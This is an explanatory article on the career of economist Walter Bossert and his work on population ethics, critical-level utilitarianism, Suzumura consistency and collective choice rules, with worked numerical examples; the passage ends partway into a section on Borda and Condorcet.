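# Walter Bossert: career and work of a social choice economist at the Université de Montréal

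## Bossert's field and career

Walter Bossert is an economist who trained at the University of Karlsruhe in Germany and became a professor at the Université de Montréal in 2000. He uses mathematical axioms to study how a society should rank outcomes, especially when the outcomes differ in how many people live.

Bossert's field is social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences or levels of well-being into a collective ranking or decision. It overlaps with welfare economics, the study of which policies and distributions of goods make a society better off. A voting rule is an example of social choice because it turns many voters' rankings into one result. A government also makes a social choice when it judges that a tax reform is worth having although it helps some households and hurts others. Bossert explained the subject to a general audience in an interview for *L’Éconolien*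 (2000), the bulletin of the Université de Montréal's Département de sciences économiques. He traced it to Condorcet and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and dated its mathematical form to 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow published *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

### Arrow's problem and the language of axioms

Suppose three voters rank three options, x, y and z. The first prefers x to y and y to z, the second prefers y to z and z to x, and the third prefers z to x and x to y. Two voters prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so majority voting produces a cycle. The cycle violates transitivity, the requirement that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.

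Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He wanted a social ranking that was transitive and complete (able to compare any two options, allowing ties). The rule had to work whatever preferences people had, follow those preferences when they were unanimous, rank each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, and give no single person the power to decide everything. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are finitely many people and at least three options.

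In the interview, Bossert responded to the theorem as a self-declared utilitarian. Arrow's rules use only rankings, which record that someone prefers x to y, but not by how much or whether that person is better or worse off than anyone else. He held that questions of fairness cannot be answered, and Arrow's dilemma cannot be satisfactorily solved, without accepting that gains and losses are measurable and that comparisons between people are possible. Other responses to the theorem include requiring less than full transitivity and giving up completeness, and Bossert later worked on both.

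The measurable quantity is utility, which in this literature is a number for how well a person's whole life goes. Zero means a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding for the person who lives it. Most of Bossert's work on population also assumes welfarism, the view that outcomes should be ranked only by the utilities of the people who live in them. This assumption is strong because a welfarist must call two outcomes equally good if they contain the same people at the same utilities, even if the people in one of them got what they have by theft. Welfarists can reply that whatever is bad about theft eventually makes somebody's life go worse, but this will not satisfy a critic who thinks that rights matter in themselves.

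An axiom is a precisely stated requirement on a ranking. The best known is the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, under which one outcome is better than another if everyone is better off in it. In a society of two people, with their utilities written as a pair, the principle ranks (4, 4) above (3, 3). It does not rank (4, 4) against (5, 1), because the first person is better off in (5, 1). The principle alone therefore gives a very incomplete ranking. It also gives no grounds for a transfer from rich to poor, which was the limitation Bossert raised in the interview.

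Under another axiom, moving a unit of utility from one person to another, with nobody else affected, leaves the outcome equally good. Moving two units turns (5, 1) into (3, 3), so these are equally good. By the Pareto principle, (4, 4) is better than (3, 3), so by transitivity it is also better than (5, 1). The same steps work for any two distributions among the same people. Each distribution is as good as an equal division of its total, so the one with the larger total is better. Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities, is therefore the only transitive ranking that meets both axioms.

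A result of this kind, called a characterization, shows which rankings satisfy a given list of axioms. It doesn't prove that utilitarianism is correct. Someone who thinks that a unit of well-being matters more when it goes to the badly off will reject the axiom about transfers, but the theorem at least shows where the disagreement lies. Most of Bossert's papers identify exactly which commitments lead to a ranking that people find attractive or repellent.

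Both axioms in the example fall short once the number of people varies. Moving from (3, 3) to (3, 3, 1) adds a third person with a utility of 1, which raises the total from 6 to 7 but lowers the average from 3 to about 2.3. The Pareto principle can't rank the two outcomes, because the third person has no utility in the first to compare with the 1. Social choice models had traditionally avoided this difficulty by holding the population fixed, which Bossert thought far too restrictive. Both government spending on medicine and foreign aid for schools and clinics affect how fast a population grows, and he considered it absurd to evaluate them as if they did not.

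By the mid-2000s the question had a recognised place in the field. *Social Choice* (2006), a survey Bossert wrote with the economist John Weymark, covered variable-population social choice as one of its four topics. The others were Arrow's problem in economic settings, decision rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences, and the axiomatic study of how to divide resources. The survey described a dramatic shift over the previous quarter century from abstract sets of alternatives to the structured ones that occur in economic problems.

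### From Karlsruhe to Montréal

Bossert's first degree, at Karlsruhe, was in *Wirtschaftsingenieurwesen*, roughly "economic engineering", which he chose because he liked mathematics. The programme included a course on social choice, which he thought was rare at that level. The course fascinated him because it put ethical questions about individual and collective decisions into mathematical form. He then went on a scholarship to the University of British Columbia in Vancouver for a master's degree, where his mentors were the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson. A fellow student there, Michel Poitevin, later headed the Montréal department.

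He went back to Karlsruhe for his doctorate and finished it in 1988. EconBiz's *Walter Bossert*, a library profile that draws on German National Library data, gives the degree as Dr. rer. pol., the German doctorate in economics and political science. The earliest publication it lists is from 1986, and it lists ten discussion papers from Karlsruhe's institute for economic theory and operations research. In his early work at Karlsruhe he collaborated with Frank Stehling, and the two published together again in 2021, on price indexes.

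By his own account in the Département de sciences économiques bulletin, Bossert then taught at British Columbia from 1989 to 1991, at the University of Waterloo in Ontario from 1991 to 1997, and at the University of Nottingham in England from 1997 until his move to Montréal. He spent sabbaticals at the University of Sydney and at Rice University in Houston, and made shorter visits to Barcelona, Maastricht and Tilburg. The Vancouver connection seems to have mattered most. EconBiz lists 49 of his papers in British Columbia's discussion series and six in Waterloo's, although he taught at Waterloo three times as long, most likely because he kept writing with Blackorby and Donaldson after he left Vancouver.

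Bossert became a full professor (*professeur titulaire*) at Montréal on 1 April 2000, one of four recruits who brought the department to 27 professors. When an interviewer asked why he had come, he first named a colleague, Yves Sprumont, with whom he already had research under way. The Département de sciences économiques still listed him at the same rank in its *Rapport d'activités* for 2012-2013, 2015-2017 and 2020-2021.

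Bossert has also belonged to the Centre interuniversitaire de recherche en économie quantitative (CIREQ), a Montréal centre that brings together researchers from several Quebec universities and runs conferences, workshops and a visitor programme. EconBiz lists the year 2000 beside both his professorship and CIREQ, but according to CIREQ's *about us* page, the centre was created in 2002, so he must have joined it in 2002 or later.

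His current status is less clear. EconPapers' *Details about Walter Bossert*, an author profile last updated in February 2026, still lists the department and CIREQ as his workplaces. But in August 2026, CIREQ's *Research Axes*, which lists the centre's researchers by subject, did not include him, even under fair resource allocation, where several of his former colleagues in economic theory appear. He may have retired from active duties, but neither page confirms this. He was still publishing in 2025, when he produced a working paper on a voting rule.

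### Collaborators and subjects

CitEc, a citation database for economics, lists 124 articles, three books and eight chapters by Bossert. He wrote most of them with co-authors, and his subjects tend to vary with the co-author.

Bossert's collaboration with Blackorby and Donaldson is the oldest of his major ones and produced his best-known work. By 2000 the three were finishing a book with the provisional title *Population Ethics*, and in 2005 they published *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics*. Its central idea is the critical level, the utility at which adding a person, with everyone else unaffected, makes an outcome neither better nor worse. They also wrote on the foundations of welfarism, asking which axioms require ranking outcomes by utilities alone. In 2021 Bossert and Nick Baigent published a long interview with Donaldson, and around the same time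 Bossert wrote a chapter on critical levels for the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*.

In 2000, Bossert and Sprumont set out to study how far the social choices that are possible depend on the structure of the economy. Their later papers, listed in RePEc's index of his publications, *Walter Bossert*, deal with choice and strategy. In a 2013 *Econometrica* article, they proved that for any rule that picks one option from every menu, however erratic, there is a game in which rational players, reasoning backwards from the last move, would produce exactly those picks. An observer who sees only a group's final choices therefore cannot refute the hypothesis that its members are playing such a game rationally. The two also shared research grants with their colleague Lars Ehlers, including one of 193,600 Canadian dollars for 2016 to 2021 on the foundations of resource-allocation mechanisms.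 Sprumont has since moved to Deakin University in Australia, which EconPapers' *Details about Yves Sprumont* lists as his workplace.

Kotaro Suzumura, a Japanese social choice theorist, became a frequent co-author of Bossert's in the mid-2000s. They studied how coherent a person's or a society's judgments have to be, and much of their work builds on a condition weaker than transitivity that is now named after Suzumura. They collected this work in a book, *Consistency, Choice, and Rationality* (2010), and later also studied voting rules. Suzumura visited Montréal in March 2013. Two years later Bossert and the economist Marc Fleurbaey published an interview with him, and when Suzumura died in 2020, Bossert wrote his obituary in *Social Choice and Welfare*, the field's specialist journal.

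Bossert's work with Conchita D'Ambrosio, which also began in the mid-2000s, is more closely tied to data. They devised measures of deprivation, poverty over time, movement up and down the income ranking, and economic insecurity. Their method is still axiomatic, in that they state what a good measure must do and then derive its formula, but other researchers can calculate the resulting indices from household surveys. With Andrew Clark and Anthony Lepinteur, they later related economic insecurity to people's political preferences.

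Much of Bossert's recent research is on voting. In 2021 he, Salvador Barberà and Suzumura published a paper, first circulated in 2019, on a voting rule proposed by Pierre Daunou, a politician of the French Revolution. Barberà and Bossert then returned to the old debate over Condorcet's method of pairwise majorities and Jean-Charles de Borda's method of points, and with Juan Moreno-Ternero they applied Borda's method to ranking wines. In the same years Bossert began to publish with two Japanese economists, Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga. With them he returned to population ethics, now using thresholds and rankings that leave some comparisons open.

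A few papers fall outside these lines of research. In a 2013 paper in *Biology and Philosophy*, Bossert, Chloe Qi and Weymark used social choice theory to ask how biologists should measure the fitness of a group of organisms. This problem is formally close to assessing how well a society is doing based on how well its members are doing.

### Editorial posts and honours

Bossert's recorded honours consist mainly of service to journals and to one learned society. The Département de sciences économiques lists him as an associate editor of *Social Choice and Welfare* from 1997 to 2019, of *Mathematical Social Sciences* from 2007 to 2019, and of the *Review of Income and Wealth* from 2018. Its report for 2012–13 also lists *Economics and Philosophy*, from 2006. Associate editors help judge submissions, so these posts reflect his standing as a specialist. The journals span the same range as his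 work, from formal theory to ethics and income measurement.

He also sat on the council of the Society for Social Choice and Welfare from 2014 to 2019. The society is the field's international association, and its congresses draw philosophers, mathematicians and political scientists as well as economists. The prize sections of the department's reports for 2012–13 and 2020–21 list no prize or fellowship for him.

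## Critical levels: the work with Blackorby and Donaldson

When two outcomes contain different numbers of people, the two most familiar forms of utilitarianism both give answers that are hard to accept.

*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2022) compares ten people who each have a utility of 10 with 101 people who each have a utility of 1. Total utilitarianism ranks the larger group as better because its total utility is 101, while the smaller group's is 100. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general form of this result the repugnant conclusion: for any population of very good lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better.

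Average utilitarianism avoids that result but makes the value of a new life depend on people long dead. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, showed this by adding Euclid to one of Parfit's examples. A parent has a disabled child whose utility will be 0 without extra resources. The parent can either spend the resources on that child, giving the parent a utility of 6 and the child 5, or have a second child and spend them there, giving the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. Euclid's utility is the same either way. If it was 4, average utility is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so having one child is better. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having two is better. The parent would therefore have to find out how well Euclid's life went before deciding whether to have another child.

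Average utilitarianism can even favour creating a life that is not worth living. Two people with utilities of 6 and −14 have an average of −4, so adding someone at −2 counts as an improvement.

### The formula

Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, proposed a family of rankings called critical-level generalized utilitarianism. Parfit had also suggested a fixed critical level. In this family the value of an outcome is

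Σ [g(u) − g(c)],

where the sum runs over everyone who ever lives, u is a person's lifetime utility and c is the critical level. The function g is continuous and increasing, with g(0) = 0, and it expresses the ranking's attitude to inequality. If g(u) = u, a unit of utility counts the same whoever gets it. If g flattens out as u rises, a unit counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. One simple version leaves positive utilities alone and doubles negative ones. With g(u) = u and c = 0, the formula is total utilitarianism.

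Bossert joined the project in the 1990s. With Blackorby and Donaldson, he worked out which axioms single out this family, extended it to people living at different times and to choices with uncertain results, and compared it with its rivals. In *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (1996), they also devised versions that leave some pairs of alternatives unranked.

If g(u) = u and c = 2, ten people at 10 contribute 8 each and score 80. A thousand people at 1 contribute −1 each and score −1,000, and adding more of them would only lower the score, so the formula avoids the repugnant conclusion. A large population with slightly better lives can still rank above the ten, since a thousand people at 2.1 score 100. Raising c to 5 would reverse that ranking, but then adding someone at 4, whose life is well worth living, would make the outcome worse.

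The same arithmetic leads to the best-known objection to critical levels. With c = 2, adding one person at −10 lowers the total by 12, while adding a hundred people at 1 lowers it by 100. Under the principle, it is therefore better to add one person whose life is not worth living than a hundred people whose lives are. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

A positive critical level does not imply that people below it would be better dead. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) considered two people with lifetime utilities of 4 and 1, again with c = 2. Their score is 2 − 1 = 1. If ending the second person's life early would lower that person's lifetime utility to 0, the score falls to 2 − 2 = 0, because the critical level is still subtracted for someone who has lived. But if the second person does not yet exist,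 the first person alone scores 2, so it is better not to create the second. The formula must use lifetime utilities because a rule that adds up only the present moment's utilities would treat a death as a reduction in population.

### The 1995 theorem

The formula gives a plausible answer in some cases and an awkward one in others, so examples alone aren't enough to decide whether to accept it. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert derived it from axioms in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, published in *Econometrica* in 1995. In their model, outcomes can differ in how many people ever live and in those people's birth dates, lengths of life and lifetime utilities.

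The central axiom is independence of the utilities of the dead. Suppose a government is choosing between two policies, and some people's lives are already over. Their birth dates, lengths of life and utilities are the same under both policies. The axiom requires that the ranking of the policies not depend on how well those lives went. When population size can vary, the ranking must also not depend on whether those people ever existed.

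This requirement looks weak, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) pointed out in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation* that it has no force by itself if all generations overlap. It becomes powerful when combined with a strong form of the Pareto principle, under which two outcomes with the same people at the same lifetime utilities are equally good, regardless of when those people are born or how long they live. The argument, which the three also set out in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (1999), is roughly as follows.

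1. Suppose a decision affects some people and leaves others exactly as well off. Imagine that the unaffected people had lived in the distant past, with the same lifetime utilities. By the Pareto principle, each outcome is as good as it was before the change of dates.
2. The unaffected people are now among the dead, so their utilities cannot influence the ranking. Moving them back to their original dates changes nothing. The ranking is therefore independent of everyone the decision leaves unaffected, alive or dead.
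3. Add continuity (small changes in utility never cause jumps in the ranking) and anonymity (it doesn't matter who has which utility). With at least three people, a known mathematical theorem then implies that the ranking compares populations of equal size by the sum of g(u).
4. Take one population to which adding a person at some level c makes no difference in value. Since the ranking cannot depend on unaffected people, the same addition makes no difference for any other population. One critical level therefore applies everywhere.
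5. To compare ten people with seven, add three people at c to the seven. This leaves the seven's outcome exactly as good and makes the populations equal in size, so the sums of g(u) decide. Subtracting g(c) for each of the ten people on both sides gives the formula.

The theorem also excludes social discounting, the practice of giving less weight to the well-being of people born later. Suppose a planner halves the weight with each period. Someone born one period from now with a utility of 10 counts for 5, while the same person born now with a utility of 9 counts for 9. The planner therefore violates the Pareto principle by preferring the earlier birth, which makes that person worse off and benefits nobody.

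Blackorby and colleagues answered the objection that nobody could have been born in a different century by replying that their argument needs only small shifts in birth dates, and that the length of a pregnancy already varies. Readers who think that any change of birth date makes a different person can instead use a version of the axiom under which two populations with the same list of utilities are equally good, whoever the people are.

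They also answered the argument that discounting protects the present generation from excessive sacrifice. Suppose three people are born one after another. In one outcome their utilities are 28, 4 and 44, and in the other all three have 24. The undiscounted totals are 76 and 72, so the first outcome ranks higher and the first person gets 28. If each later person counts half as much as the one before, the totals are 41 and 42, so the second outcome ranks higher and the first person, whom discounting was supposed to protect, gets only 24. If the sacrifices are too great, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson would set a minimum for the present generation's utility and leave the ranking itself impartial.

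A committed discounter can still keep discounting by weakening the Pareto principle to cover only changes that leave birth dates the same. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson worked out which rankings this allows, including the standard form of discounting in economics, but declined to endorse them. The dispute is therefore about whether a change that is worse for someone and better for no one can be an improvement merely because it alters a birth date.

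### The price of independence

Steps 2 and 4 assume that a decision should not depend on the well-being, or even the existence, of people it does not affect. Blackorby and colleagues call this existence independence. They defended it by imagining a group that leaves Earth, settles a distant planet and loses all contact. If the colonists face an important decision, it seems odd that the right answer should depend on how many people live on Earth or how well they are doing. Existence independence also has a practical advantage, because nobody knows how many people have ever lived or how their lives went.

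A weaker axiom would let the ranking depend on the number of unaffected people but not on their utilities, so critical levels could change with population size. Suppose the critical level is 0 for populations of up to three and 9 for larger ones. In the family example, with Euclid included, two children are better than one whatever his utility was. If historians discover that Euclid had an equally well-off twin, the ranking reverses, because the second child would be the fifth person instead of the fourth. The three found this unattractive. They also doubted that anyone could say when a population becomes large without considering how many people the universe can support, which is a fact about what is possible rather than what is good.

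The three proved that any ranking whose critical levels are never negative must imply the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion or both if it satisfies the basic axioms (the Pareto principle, continuity, anonymity and the existence of critical levels) and even the weaker form of independence. In their paper, published in final form in 2003, they therefore also examined "restricted" families that give up independence.

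The restricted version of the critical-level rule sorts outcomes into three bands by average utility. With c = 2 and g(u) = u, it ranks outcomes by the critical-level formula if their average is above 2, by average utility if it is above 0 but no higher than 2, and by total utility if it is 0 or less. Any outcome in a higher band ranks above any outcome in a lower one. A population in which everyone has utility 1, however large, falls in the middle band and ranks below ten people with utility 10, so the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion. Every population of lives worth living also ranks above every population of lives not worth living.

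But the ranking of the parent's options again depends on Euclid's utility. If it was 10, both options fall in the top band and having one child ranks higher, by 15 to 14. (The 2001 text gives the second score as 18, an arithmetical slip, since only 14 fits its conclusion.) If it was −14, both options fall in the bottom band and having two children ranks higher.

Whether the restricted rule avoids the sadistic conclusion depends on how that conclusion is defined. The rule avoids it under the definition in the 2001 version, which compares a population of only bad lives with one of only lives worth living. It fails under Sakamoto's definition, taken from Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's 2005 work, which concerns additions to an existing population. Start with ten people at 10. Adding one person at −10 gives an average of about 8.2, in the top band, while adding a hundred people at 1 gives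 about 1.8, in the middle band. The rule therefore ranks adding the bad life higher. The abstract of the published version, *The axiomatic approach to population ethics* (2003), no longer mentions the sadistic conclusion and credits the restricted families with "priority for lives worth living", which is more accurate.

Forced to choose, the three preferred the unrestricted rule with a positive critical level, because they considered existence independence more important than avoiding the sadistic conclusion. They also suspected the choice would rarely matter in practice, since decision makers who lack information about the dead must act as if they accepted independence. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) later gave a different reason to expect agreement. It proves that when the unaffected population is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes much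 as a critical-level rule would, with the unaffected people's average utility as the critical level. But the level would then depend on a historical fact, whereas Bossert and his co-authors treat it as an ethical choice.

### The case for a positive level

The three brought this research together in their 2005 book, which also covers uncertainty, consistency over time and practical applications. Its eighth chapter, *Independence of the Existence of the Dead*, returns to the 1995 model. Tarsney and Thomas cite the book as a defence of critical-level views.

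In their other work of that year, Blackorby and colleagues stated that anonymity, the Pareto principle, continuity, existence independence and the existence of at least one critical level together characterize the critical-level family. If the ranking must also avoid the repugnant conclusion, the critical level has to be positive.

A zero critical level makes every additional life worth living an improvement, which leads to the repugnant conclusion in a few steps. Adding 190 people with utility 0.5 to a population of ten people at 10 is an improvement, and it brings the average to 0.975. Sharing utility equally makes the outcome no worse, provided the ranking does not favour inequality. Raising all 200 people from 0.975 to 1 is a further improvement. So 200 people at 1 are better than ten people at 10, and similar steps work for any other numbers.

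Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson reject the first step. The philosopher Richard Sikora had defended it as an extension of the Pareto principle, arguing that existing with a good life is better for a person than never existing. They replied that someone who never exists has no interests and loses nothing, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply. This removes one argument for counting additional good lives as improvements, but it doesn't show that such lives sometimes make an outcome worse, as a positive critical level implies. The support for that claim comes from the need to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

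### Objections and rivals

The most serious objection is the sadistic conclusion. In its harsher form, any number of terrible lives, however terrible, ranks above some larger number of lives worth living. For example, with c = 2 and g(u) = u, a million people at −10 score −12 million, while thirteen million people at 1 score −13 million, which is worse.

Blackorby and colleagues replied that a million people at 1 are still better than a million at −10. They added that the ranking reverses only after millions more people at 1 join the population, and that the principle openly treats each of those additions as bad. This explains where the conclusion comes from, but a critic who thinks that lives at 1 are good will also object to treating the additions as bad.

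Their other reply was that if any available outcome has an average above the critical level, the best one does too, so nobody following the principle would choose a population of bad lives. This answers the objection about whole populations, but it does not help with additions to ten people at 10, because there the outcome with an average above the critical level is the one that contains the life at −10.

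In *Critical-Level Population Principles and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), they conceded that no principle in their family avoids both the repugnant conclusion and what they called the strong sadistic conclusion. They argued that principles that do avoid both "have significant defects". Sakamoto's results support this claim. He constructed a ranking that avoids the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion about additions, while satisfying anonymity, the Pareto principle, continuity and a requirement that transfers from rich to poor never make things worse. But part of its score disappears if anyone has a utility of zero or less, so adding a single neutral life to a flourishing population can lower the score enormously.

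In *Escaping the Repugnant Conclusion* (2014), the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber used a different rule, rank-discounted utilitarianism. In its simplest form, it ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each a slightly smaller weight than the one before. If the first weight is 1 and each later weight is 95% of the last, the weights never add up to more than 20. Any number of people at wellbeing level 1 therefore score at most 20 together, while ten people at level 10 score about 80. The rule avoids the repugnant conclusion without a positive critical level and gives priority to the badly off.

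It also makes unaffected people matter, since they take up places in the line. In the family example without Euclid, two children score higher than one, 11.1 to 10.7. If Euclid is included with a utility of 20, one child scores higher, about 28.8 to 28.3. Tarsney and Thomas class the view with average utilitarianism, as one on which the value of an outcome is not a simple sum of separate contributions. This simple form doesn't avoid the sadistic conclusion about additions either. Adding a person at −10 to ten people at 10 lowers the score from 80 to 66, but adding a hundred people at 1 lowers it to 20, because the newcomers push the happier people far down the line. Someone who shares Bossert's commitment to independence therefore has little reason to switch to this view.

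A more basic challenge is to deny that the repugnant conclusion has to be avoided at all. Zuber and a large group of co-authors took this position in a 2021 statement in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. According to Sakamoto's summary, they argued that avoiding the conclusion should not be the main or only goal in the search for a good theory of population ethics. Zuber had earlier helped to design one of the ways to avoid it.

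If they are right, the case for a positive critical level loses its main premise, but most of Bossert's theorem still holds. The independence argument still leads to the same critical level for every population. Blackorby and colleagues replaced the demand to avoid the repugnant conclusion with two others, that adding a life worth living is always good and that adding a life not worth living is always bad. They showed that the critical level must then be zero, which gives total utilitarianism or a version of it that favours the badly off. Those rankings imply the repugnant conclusion but avoid the sadistic conclusion.

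## Coherent choice, voting and economic insecurity

The critical-level rankings are transitive, and the argument for them uses transitivity at several steps. With Kotaro Suzumura, Bossert asked whether rational choice requires such a strong property. They argued that a weaker condition, which rules out one kind of contradiction, is a promising alternative if a ranking may leave some pairs of options unranked.

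### Suzumura consistency

Transitivity is hard to satisfy when the differences between options are small. A coffee drinker may find two cups equally good whenever they differ by one grain of sugar, yet prefer an unsweetened cup to one with thousands of grains. Duncan Luce used an example like this in 1956 to argue against the assumption that "equally good" is transitive. Suzumura (2007), in *Coherent Preferences, Existence of an Ordering Extension, and the Rationalizability of Choice*, also objected that the assumption requires people to detect infinitesimal differences.

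Economists have proposed several conditions weaker than transitivity. Acyclicity excludes only cycles in which every step is strict, such as x better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. Quasi-transitivity, a term coined by the economist Amartya Sen, requires "better than" to be transitive but allows "equally good" not to be. Suzumura consistency, which Suzumura proposed in 1976, excludes any cycle of "at least as good as" judgments that contains a strict "better than", so it is stronger than acyclicity.

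Suppose x is better than y, y is as good as z, and z is as good as x. These judgments violate Suzumura consistency because they form a cycle that includes a strict preference. A trader who has these judgments and accepts any swap for something at least as good will trade x for z and then z for y. The trader now has something worse than x and would pay to get x back, after which the same trades can be repeated.

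In *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, the manuscript of their 2010 book, Bossert and Suzumura (2009) pointed out that Suzumura consistency is exactly the condition that prevents such a "money pump". But their argument relies on swaps between equally good options. A trader who swaps only for a strict improvement would keep x, and acyclicity would be enough to protect them.

Suppose a person judges x to be as good as y and y as good as z, but has no view on how x compares with z. These judgments are not transitive, because transitivity would require x to be at least as good as z. They satisfy Suzumura consistency, because none of them is a strict preference. The table adds two cases.

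| Judgments | Transitive | Quasi-transitive | Suzumura consistent | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x as good as y, y as good as z, x and z unranked | no | yes | yes | yes |
| x better than y, y better than z, x and z unranked | no | no | yes | yes |
| x better than y, y as good as z, z as good as x | no | yes | no | yes |
| x better than y, y better than z, z better than x | no | no | no | no |

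The condition allows missing judgments but not conflicting ones, so Luce's coffee drinker violates it. The drinker calls every neighbouring pair of cups equally good but prefers the first cup to the last, and these judgments form a closed chain with a strict preference in it. The drinker could satisfy the condition by declining to compare neighbouring cups. Anyone who ranks every pair, however, has to be fully transitive. If x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, the condition prevents z from being better than x, so x must rank at least as high as z.

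### Completing a ranking

Suzumura also proved that a set of judgments has an ordering extension if and only if the set is Suzumura consistent. An ordering extension is a complete and transitive ranking that preserves every tie and strict preference in the set.

Consistency is necessary for a completion to exist. If the judgments contain a chain that returns to its start with a strict step, any ranking that keeps them all contains the same chain and cannot be transitive. Consistency is also sufficient. Adding every comparison that follows from a chain makes the judgments transitive, and consistency ensures that none of these additions turns a strict preference into a tie. The enlarged set then has a completion, because a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 shows that every transitive relation has one.

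In the first row of the table, this procedure ranks all three options as equally good. In the second, it ranks x above z. The third row has no completion, because x would have to be both better than y and, by way of z, no better than y.

Szpilrajn had shown only that transitivity is enough for a completion to exist. Bossert (2018), in *Suzumura-consistent relations*, called Suzumura's result "a major step forward" because it gives a condition that is both sufficient and necessary. A person whose judgments meet this condition may simply not have finished ranking the options, whereas someone whose judgments violate it must take back at least one before any complete and transitive ranking is possible. The theorem doesn't determine how to complete the ranking. If x is better than y and z is unranked against both, z can go at the top, in the middle or at the bottom.

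### Consistency, Choice, and Rationality

The 2010 book applies the condition first to individual choice and then to collective choice. It starts from revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson founded in 1938 to study consumers through their purchases instead of their unobservable utility. Bossert and Suzumura asked which patterns of choice could come from someone who always picks the options at least as good as everything else available. The answer depends on how coherent that person's preferences have to be.

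Suppose someone would take either w or x when offered those two, picks x over y, and picks y over z, but picks only w when offered w, x and z together. A transitive preference can't explain this, because it would rank x above z by way of y. Then x would be at least as good as both w and z, and the person would have been willing to pick it too. A Suzumura-consistent preference can leave x and z unranked, which makes w the only option at least as good as the other two. This explanation works only if the person never has to choose between just x and z, since any choice between them would contradict it. Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity, therefore matters most when people face a limited range of menus.

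The book also answers an objection from Sen, who doubted that anyone could judge choices inconsistent without knowing the reasons behind them. A polite dinner guest may take nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but take an apple when there are two. Under standard theory this is inconsistent, because adding a second apple should not make the first more attractive than nothing. Bossert and Suzumura added a list of choices that a social norm forbids, such as taking the last apple. The chosen option then only has to be at least as good as the options the norm allows.

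They put almost no restrictions on the list. A norm that forbids everything a person did not choose would make any behaviour look rational, so the theory can be tested only with independent evidence of what the norm is.

Another chapter studies an even weaker standard, which requires only that people avoid options worse than a reference point, such as what they already have. This allows for the observed tendency to favour the status quo while still assuming that each person has a single underlying preference.

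### Arrow's theorem with gaps allowed

Suzumura consistency offers a way around Arrow's theorem only if the social ranking may be incomplete, because a complete and consistent ranking is transitive, which makes the theorem apply. Two earlier results had shown that some other ways around the theorem achieve little. Sen kept completeness and weakened transitivity to quasi-transitivity. Only one rule then satisfies axioms close to Arrow's that also treat all voters alike, and it ranks two options as equally good whenever voters disagree about which is better. John Weymark kept transitivity and gave up completeness, and the only rule left was the Pareto rule, which leaves such pairs unranked. Under both rules, a single dissenter can stop society from ranking one option above another.

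Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2008, required social rankings to be Suzumura consistent and imposed four axioms:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of complete, transitive individual rankings.
- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does society, and if at least one of them strictly prefers x, society does too.
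- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which voters hold which preferences.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike, and ranks each pair using only people's rankings of that pair.

They proved that every such rule amounts to a list of winning splits. If w people prefer x to y and ℓ people prefer y to x, society ranks x above y when that split is on the list. All splits without opponents must be on it. With m options in total, a split with opponents may be on the list only if

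w > (m − 1)ℓ.

With three options, supporters must outnumber opponents by more than two to one. In the three-voter cycle under majority voting, two voters support each step and one opposes it, so the cycle would remain if a two-to-one split were enough.

Seven voters with strict, transitive rankings cannot produce a three-step majority cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) if each majority is five to two. Each voter must disagree with at least one step, so there would be at least seven disagreements, but two opponents on each of three steps make only six.

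The weaker condition therefore allows rules other than the Pareto rule only when there are more voters than options. With five voters and five options, even a four-to-one majority is too small, because more than four votes are needed. Elections usually have far more voters than candidates, and in those cases the theorem allows rules that can override a minority.

Bossert and Suzumura illustrated this with three options and four voters, under a rule that lets a three-to-one majority decide. Two voters rank the options xyz, one zxy and one yzx. The rule ranks x above y and y above z, each by three votes to one, but does not rank x against z because the voters split evenly. The Pareto rule would rank none of the three pairs.

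The axioms also allow some odd rules. With seven voters and three options, a rule may accept a five-to-two split and reject a six-to-one split, so an option can lose its advantage by gaining a supporter. Adding an axiom that extra support never hurts an option would exclude such rules. The journal version, *A characterization of consistent collective choice rules* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008), had an erratum, but the book restates the theorem with the same inequality.

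As a result, many pairs of candidates remain unranked. If 100 voters all have strict preferences among three candidates, one candidate can rank above another with 67 votes to 33 but not with 66 to 34. With ten candidates, the minimum is 91 to 9. Most contested elections would produce no ranking of the leading candidates.

Completing the ranking afterwards does not fully avoid Arrow's theorem. Suzumura's theorem guarantees that the ranking from each set of votes can be completed, but a method for choosing a completion every time would itself be a complete and transitive social ranking rule. It would therefore have to violate one of Arrow's conditions, most likely the one that a pair's ranking depends only on people's preferences about that pair.

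### Borda and Condorcet without voters

Later, Bossert worked with Salvador Barberà on rules that do decide close contests. Suppose three voters rank the options in the order xyz and two rank them yzx. Under Condorcet's majority method, x wins because it beats both y and z by three votes to two. Borda's method gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so y wins with 7 points to 6 for x and 2 for z.

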